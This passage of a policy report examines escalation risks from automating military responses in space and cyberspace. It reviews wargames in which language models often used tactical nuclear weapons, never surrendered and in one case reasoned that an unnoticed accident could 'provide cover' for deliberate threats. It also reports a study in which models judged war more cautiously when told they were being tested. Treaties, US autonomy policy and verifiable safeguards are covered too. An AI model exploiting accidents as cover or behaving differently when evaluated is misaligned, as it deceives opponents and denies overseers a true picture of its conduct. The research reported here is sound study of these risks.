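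Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war was much rarer, and Gemini was the only model to choose it deliberately, which it did once. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, even when it was losing.

Sources describe this study's 95 per cent figure differently. Payne reports that both sides made nuclear signals, such as alerts or threats, in 95 per cent of games, and King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) also refers to threats. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) gives 95 per cent as the share of games with tactical nuclear use. Both could be correct, because the lower rates count each model separately, whereas a game counts towards the share with tactical nuclear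 use if only one side uses a weapon.

Two of Payne's results bear on automated responses, and the first concerns deadlines. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games and lost every game against the other models. With one, it used them in every game and won three quarters of the time. The deadline was a final turn, and the models still had as long as before to work out each move. The result therefore shows what a model may do when a loss is about to become permanent, not when it has only seconds to decide. Payne also notes that the games with deadlines had different scenarios, which may account for some of the change.

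The game also simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a model's chosen action with a more escalatory one and informing only that model. Its opponent saw the action and had to guess whether it was intended. These accidents occurred in 86 per cent of games. Both times GPT-5.2 started an all-out nuclear war, an accident had escalated a choice that was already extreme. Some models tried to exploit their own accidents. In one game, Claude reasoned that an accident its opponent didn't know about could "provide cover" for deliberate nuclear threats. A government might be tempted to use a satellite misfire in the same way.

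### Why the models escalate

Panda and Reddie think the models escalate because of their training data. Classic works on nuclear strategy discuss threats and resolve much more than how to back down. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, while the doubts officials express in private rarely reach the training data. Panda and Reddie add that games between language models provide evidence about how the models behave, but little about how human leaders would.

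In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) suspect that AI players escalate because of the rules of the game. The two analysts work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, another American nuclear weapons laboratory. They had AI players manage a border crisis between two nuclear powers. The players avoided war when they set their own aims, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the rules instead required that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

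League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so their results are weak evidence at best. Their players also wrote their own moves, while Payne's chose from a list, and either difference could explain the results. League and Dawson propose running a few hundred games with one model to find out which one does. The answer would matter for an agent that defends a satellite, because somebody has to give it a goal.

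In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100, for 32 combinations of costs and benefits. Half of the 12,800 prompts began with a sentence saying that the model was being tested for alignment with human values. That sentence lowered the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's average fell. The probability of success was the most important factor for 17 of the models without the sentence, but civilian casualties became the most important factor for 12 when it was added.

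Chupilkin's result is a problem for an armed force that wants to test a planning tool before using it. If the tool can detect that it is being tested, it may act more cautiously than it will in service. Chupilkin does not claim that the models were being deceptive.

Framing and language can also affect how much models escalate. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) had eight models play out a dispute over Greenland, and all eight escalated more when the prompt primed them for coercion. Escalation there included economic pressure and harsh words, so the result is weak evidence about the use of weapons. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models the same decision in an invented conflict and varied only the language. Some recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

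### The same question, five times

The largest of the new studies suggests that a single answer from a model is weak evidence. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios for *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* and varied the country the model was advising and, in some cases, the wording. This produced 9,514 prompts. They gave each of eight models every prompt five times, shuffling the possible answers each time, and collected about 380,000 responses.

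In the scenarios about escalation, a model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43 per cent of prompts. For 24 per cent, the same model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear response in others. If the runs are independent and a model gives its usual answer with probability *p*, it gives that answer in all five runs with probability *p*⁵. Agreement on 43 per cent of prompts then means that *p* averages at most about 84 per cent, so an officer who asks once will get something other than the model's usual answer at least 15 per cent of the time.

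Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, but it also chose nuclear use most often, though in only 1.9 per cent of responses. All the models chose nuclear threats much more often, in between 8 and 22 per cent of responses. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31 per cent of responses when advising North Korea and in about 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that this difference isn't necessarily bias, since real countries have different nuclear strategies.

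These rates are much lower than Payne's, but the two studies measured different things. Jensen and colleagues asked for a single choice from a short list, while Payne's models had many turns to reach the nuclear threshold. Jensen and colleagues also had no human answers for comparison, so their study can't show whether experts would be more consistent than the models.

All these studies are more relevant to software that advises commanders than to software on a satellite, because the models played national leaders and chose broad policies rather than steering a spacecraft or isolating an infected computer. The simulations give reason to doubt that a planning tool would recommend the same response to the same attack twice. None of them appears to have tested whether such a tool would do worse in space than in cyberspace, so they give no reason to expect that it would.

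### An experiment that would compare the two domains

A direct comparison would need the same crisis in both domains. Suppose two teams of officers and officials play rival governments, and one team suddenly loses a communications link that its troops depend on. In the space version, a satellite fails soon after a foreign satellite approaches it. In the cyber version, a data centre fails soon after a foreign intruder enters its network. Both versions have the same number of affected troops, repair time, decision window and quality of evidence. Attacks cause half of the failures, and innocent faults cause the other half.

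The organisers also vary who responds. Sometimes an officer chooses from a list of options that range from protecting the remaining links to disabling one of the rival's. Sometimes software acts first and notifies the officer afterwards. Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) set a precedent for this kind of change in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, modifying a commercial tabletop game so that players could use both remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles.

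If the software chooses harsher responses than the officers, those choices alone could explain any additional escalation. In some crises, the software should therefore repeat an officer's exact response from an earlier crisis. The rival team could then react to the same response, sometimes knowing that a machine chose it and sometimes knowing that a person did. This would also test whether a rival accepts the excuse that software was to blame, which the surveys on cyberattacks have not tested.

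After every turn, the organisers ask both teams privately whether the conflict has become significantly more intense or wider. If either says yes, the crisis has escalated. The result that matters is how much more automation adds to escalation in one domain than in the other:

(space with software − space with people) − (cyberspace with software − cyberspace with people)

Each term is the share of crises that escalate. If software raises the share from 30 to 45 per cent in space and leaves it at 30 per cent in cyberspace, the result is 15 percentage points. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the organisers would need about 300 crises in each of the four groups, or 1,200 in all. They would need more if the same people played repeatedly, because each person's choices would be related. Testing only whether software increases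 escalation in space would require about 320 crises in all.

Few armed forces could spare enough officers for 1,200 crises, so language models might have to play most of them. Human teams would play a smaller set of the same crises to check whether the models behave similarly. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) used this approach in other geopolitical simulations, giving students and six models the same reading and options. The organisers would need to use several models, keep their versions fixed, vary the goals and avoid telling the models they were in a test.

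One problem with matching the two versions is that it removes much of what makes space and cyberspace different. Debris lasts for years, a satellite in low Earth orbit may be out of contact, and an intruder's code can spread. The matched version would show whether people react differently to a crisis simply because it is in space. A second set of crises could then restore the differences one at a time, starting with how long people have to decide and whether the damage is permanent. If automation became riskier in space only after the damage became permanent, it might also be riskier in a cyberattack that destroyed equipment nobody could replace.

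## Which rules and design choices could limit escalation?

No treaty bars a government from letting software choose and carry out a military response in orbit or on a network. Bratu and Azcárate Ortega found in 2025 that no binding rules explicitly cover AI in space. Older rules still apply to the software's actions but leave large gaps, so limiting escalation depends heavily on voluntary measures and on how armed forces design their systems.

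### Treaties and UN resolutions

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction in orbit but allows conventional ones. It also requires a country to consult another before doing anything it expects to interfere harmfully with that country's peaceful use of space, though it is unclear how far this duty applies in wartime. A program that starts jamming within seconds leaves no time to consult, so to comply, a government would have to discuss the program with its rivals before switching it on, which seems unlikely.

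The 1972 Liability Convention makes a country pay for damage its satellite causes to another country's satellite in orbit only if the first country, or someone it is responsible for, was at fault. If software moves a satellite in response to a false alarm and the satellite hits one belonging to a third country, its owner could argue that nobody was at fault because the software worked as designed.

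In December 2022 the UN General Assembly called on countries not to carry out destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles. The vote was 155 to 9. Russia and China voted against, and India was among the nine countries that abstained. The resolution is not binding, and it covers only tests, not attacks in a war. It also leaves out weapons fired from orbit, such as the one China reportedly tested in October 2026. No country appears to have destroyed a satellite with a missile since Russia did in November 2021. That is weak evidence that the resolution works, because there was also an eleven-year gap between the American shot of 2008 and the Indian test of 2019, when no such resolution existed.

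The UN General Assembly endorsed eleven voluntary norms for cyberspace in 2015. One is that countries should not damage each other's critical infrastructure, but an intruder who leaves dormant code in a power station has arguably not damaged anything yet. Another is that governments should consider all the relevant information after an incident, including the wider context and the difficulty of attribution. They could not do this if their software retaliated within seconds.

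In July 2025, countries agreed to set up a permanent UN forum on cyber security. The talks on space are less advanced. A UN working group that runs until 2028 has to combine two approaches that have competed for years. Russia and China want a treaty against weapons in space, while Western governments have mostly preferred rules about behaviour. Since a repair craft could also be used as a weapon, a ban on weapons would need an agreed definition and probably inspections. Other countries can observe behaviour more easily than they can identify a weapon, but rules about behaviour would leave the weapons in place.

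Governments discuss military AI in a separate set of talks. The UN General Assembly passed a broad resolution on it in December 2024. In February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries at a summit in Spain endorsed a declaration on its use, but the United States and China did not. Other talks in Geneva deal with lethal autonomous weapons, which still have no agreed international definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Even a ban on these weapons might not cover attacks that disable uncrewed satellites, because such attacks kill nobody directly.

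### The American directive on autonomous weapons

The United States has a fairly detailed public policy on autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. It requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot. A weapon that can select and engage targets by itself once activated normally needs approval from three senior officials before development, and again before it enters service. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need.

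The directive does not apply to cyberspace capabilities or to unarmed platforms. It presumably covers armed satellites because, although it does not mention satellites, it includes space platforms among the platforms that people can operate remotely. The table shows how its wording applies to five possible systems.

| System | Does the 2023 directive apply? | Does it require senior review? |
|---|---|---|
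| An unarmed satellite that dodges by itself | No | No |
| Software that hacks a satellite by itself | No | No |
| An orbital jammer that picks its own targets | Yes | Probably not, if it counts as non-lethal |
| A bodyguard satellite that shoots at attackers under an operator's supervision | Yes | Unclear |
| An orbital weapon that picks and destroys satellites unsupervised | Yes | Yes |

It is unclear whether the directive's exemption covers the bodyguard satellite. The exemption applies to supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous "vehicles and/or vessels", and a satellite may not count as either. The operator must also be able to intervene before the damage becomes unacceptable. A weapon in low Earth orbit would not meet this condition for much of the day unless other satellites relayed its signals, because it would often be out of contact with ground stations.

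Because the directive excludes cyberspace, it would cover a jammer but not a piece of malware, even if both could silence the same satellite for the same hour. Other rules govern American cyber operations, but many are classified, so outsiders can't tell whether they are stricter.

The 2023 text may also be out of date. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and to review it every year. No new version appears to be public as of 5 December. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports Senator Ruben Gallego's concern that the "compressed" timetable could put American troops and allies at risk.

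Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommends tightening the existing definitions. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes a broader change, which would treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as itself a weapon system. If the Pentagon adopted that change, ground-based software that chose targets for an orbital jammer could need the same scrutiny as the jammer.

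Congress may add its own limits. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes a provision meant to keep the lethal use of force under human authority. The word "lethal" might exclude most attacks on satellites, as it might in the Geneva talks.

AI companies probably cannot impose limits that the Pentagon rejects. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic in early 2026, after the company refused to drop safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. Under the White House memorandum, agencies must now ensure that no company can disable a military AI system, or materially change it without the government's approval.

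### Six practical measures

Governments could adopt several measures without waiting for a treaty.

| Measure | Failure it addresses | Can other countries verify it? | Does it suit both domains? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of close approaches | A peaceful approach looks like an attack | Mostly: they can see an unannounced approach, but not the purpose of an announced one | Space only, since spies won't announce an intrusion |
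| Keep-out distances | An attacker nearby leaves too little warning | Yes, where tracking is good | Mainly space; a list of forbidden networks is the nearest cyber equivalent |
| Crisis hotlines | A government takes an accident for an attack | They can test whether someone answers | Both |
| Shared tracking data | Someone acts on wrong or missing data | Partly, by comparing it with commercial tracking | Mainly space; network defenders can share malware samples |
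| Limits on what software may do alone | Software attacks without a person's decision | Hardly at all | Both |
| Automatic responses restricted to evasion or isolation | A false alarm leads to an attack on someone else | Partly in orbit, hardly at all on a network | Both |

Advance notice of close approaches could make alarms much more reliable. In the earlier example, where 1 event in 1,000 was hostile, only about 9 per cent of the software's alarms were right. If owners announced nine in ten harmless events and the software ignored those, about half of its alarms would be right. This assumes that attackers never give notice, although one could announce an inspection as cover for an attack.

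This kind of contact has a small precedent. In October 2025, a NASA official said that China's space agency had warned NASA of a possible collision for the first time and offered to move its own satellite.

A satellite that dodges automatically could publish its new orbit and the reason for the move. In Sandia's model, such explanations play a large part in preventing escalation. But publishing the orbit would help a real attacker follow the satellite, so the owner might prefer to wait a few hours before doing so.

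Keep-out distances are hard to set because satellites in crowded orbits often pass near one another. If 8,000 satellites were spread evenly between 500 and 600 km and passed one another at an average of 10 km per second, each would have another satellite come within 50 km about 900 times a day. A useful rule would have to count only satellites that approach slowly or stay nearby, so it would not cover an attacker arriving at high speed on a crossing orbit.

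The distance also has to be large enough to leave time to respond. Cosmos 2612 drifted at 79 metres per second in early October 2026. At that speed, a satellite covers 50 km in about ten minutes, and an hour's warning would require a distance of about 280 km. No country can impose such a zone by itself, because the Outer Space Treaty forbids claims to any part of space. A country could only agree on a zone with others or say that it would regard a closer approach as unsafe.

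Governments already have some experience with hotlines for these problems. In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of signs of interference with their missile-warning systems if the interference could create a risk of nuclear war. In 2013, the United States and Russia set up channels for cyber incidents, and the Obama administration used one in October 2016 to warn Moscow about interference in the American election. But a hotline only helps if the other side answers. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

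Hotlines are also slow compared with software. If two programs answer each other's jamming within a second, and their governments need twenty minutes to make contact, the programs could respond 1,200 times before the governments talk. It would help to let the software respond automatically once, then require a person's approval before it repeats or strengthens the response.

Shared tracking data could settle disputes such as the one over how close Cosmos 2612 came to ICEYE-X36. But the US military leaves the orbits of many of its secret satellites out of its public catalogue, and a country may not trust an opponent's data in a crisis. If everyone relied on one database, an error in it could also mislead everyone at once. Sharing the original radar and telescope measurements would let each side check the result.

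### What software may do without asking

Armed forces can limit automated responses by action, target, duration and number. For example, a program could be free to change its own satellite's frequency, need approval to jam someone else's signal, and have no means of firing a weapon. Directive 3000.09 already sets a similar limit by requiring a weapon to stop or ask an operator if it can't finish an engagement within the time and area its commanders intended. Time limits work well in orbit, but geographic limits are of little use for a satellite that keeps circling the Earth.

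Designers also have to decide what the software does if an enemy jams the link to the operator. If the software may attack without the link, jamming or a radio failure could cause an unauthorised attack. Allowing it only to protect itself is therefore safer in most cases. This restriction gives the enemy some freedom to act, but more relay satellites would reduce that freedom by making the link harder to cut.

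Governments could bar software from attacking some targets altogether. Raju recommends limiting attacks on strategically significant space systems, and satellites that serve nuclear forces are the obvious candidates. But a list of protected satellites would reveal to rivals which ones matter most, and rivals may refuse to spare a satellite that also guides conventional forces. A government could instead keep a secret list of foreign satellites that its software must never attack. Nobody else could verify this, but it would still prevent some of the worst mistakes.

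In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement doesn't cover automated attacks on the satellites that warn of a nuclear strike, even though such an attack could leave a president facing that decision.

The simplest limit is to restrict automatic responses to evasion and isolation. This rules out automatic attacks, whatever the software's error rate, but the permitted responses can still cause harm. An opponent could approach a satellite repeatedly to drain its fuel, or fake an intrusion so that the software cuts a base off from its own supplies. Designers could limit such harm by allowing the satellite only a few automatic burns and keeping its escape routes away from other countries' sensitive satellites. On a network, the software could isolate single machines automatically, while an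 officer decides whether to disconnect a whole base.

### Why movement is easier to check than software

Other countries can check where a satellite goes much more easily than what its software may do. If Russia had signed an agreement on keep-out distances, it would have had trouble denying that Cosmos 2612 had breached it. But tracking works less well for small objects and just after an unexpected burn, and it can't show whether a person or a program ordered the manoeuvre.

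Some arms control agreements have protected the satellites used to verify compliance. The New START treaty barred the United States and Russia from interfering with each other's means of verification, including satellites, but it expired in February 2026.

Many cyber measures are hard to verify because inspections would reveal how a government's weapons work. An American inspector who examined a Chinese cyber weapon would learn which flaw it exploits, and the United States could then repair that flaw. A promise to stay out of nuclear command networks is hard to verify because each side would have to search its own networks for intruders and might miss a skilled one. If the defenders did find an intruder, they would still have to work out who was responsible.

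Software is also easy to change, and its owner could install a new version the day after inspectors approved the old one. This applies to a satellite's software as much as to a network's, so limits on delegation are hard to verify in both domains.

As a partial remedy, a government could publish a digital fingerprint of its response rules, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. After an accident, it could release the rules and show that nobody had rewritten them to fit its account, though it still couldn't prove that the satellite had followed them.

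### The dispute over red lines

Governments also have to decide whether to announce which acts they would treat as hostile. Galbreath and colleagues recommend that the United States define acceptable behaviour in space, alone if necessary, so that it can respond faster and with more support. The experts at their workshop thought that ambiguity slowed decisions and accustomed people to increasingly hostile behaviour. Announcing which acts are hostile can also prevent inadvertent escalation, because a rival is less likely to commit one without realising how it will be seen.

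The main objection to declaring a line is that it encourages rivals to act just short of it. If a country announces that it will treat any satellite lingering within 50 km as hostile, a rival can keep its satellite at 51 km and may still be able to jam signals or take photographs. In 2021, President Biden gave President Putin a list of 16 kinds of infrastructure that should be off limits to cyberattacks, and critics complained that the list seemed to permit attacks on everything else.

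Criminals have also argued over which targets are off limits. The ransomware group BlackMatter had promised not to attack critical infrastructure before it attacked an Iowa farm cooperative in September 2021. The cooperative protested that it was part of the food supply, and the hackers replied that it didn't count as critical infrastructure.

The military argument for leaving thresholds unstated is that an opponent who doesn't know the limit has to leave a margin. Raju cites the argument that "fear of the unknown response" may discourage attacks on important satellites, but warns that it can also lead states to assume the worst about each other. Declaring a limit can put a government under pressure to respond when an opponent crosses it. President Obama called the use of chemical weapons in Syria a red line in 2012, and his critics said he lost credibility when he did not bomb Syria after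 a large chemical attack the following year. Announcing a precise limit may also reveal to an opponent how well a country's sensors work.

Commanders also have good reasons to want fast responses. A war might begin with attacks on dozens of satellites at once, and officers could not get a minister's approval for each response. A quick response may also deny the attacker any benefit, while a slow one may come after the troops who needed the satellite have lost the battle. These arguments are strongest for protective responses, since retaliation can usually wait.

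Automation makes it harder to keep a threshold secret, because the software needs a definite rule and an opponent can test it. Suppose a satellite always dodges when another comes within a fixed distance of between 0 and 100 km. An opponent could find that distance to within 1 km in seven approaches, by halving the interval of possible values each time. The designers could vary the distance at random, but this would make the satellite's behaviour harder to explain to everyone else. If an opponent learns the threshold for a dodge, the satellite's operator loses some fuel and some surprise. If the automatic response is an attack, an opponent who knows what triggers it can provoke one at a convenient moment and then claim to be the victim.

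A government can also announce which acts it considers hostile without saying how it would respond. This would suit missile-warning satellites, because a rival that misjudges which acts count as hostile could set off a nuclear crisis. The owner of an ordinary imaging satellite has less to fear from a misunderstanding, and may prefer to leave the operator of an approaching satellite unsure of what it would consider hostile.
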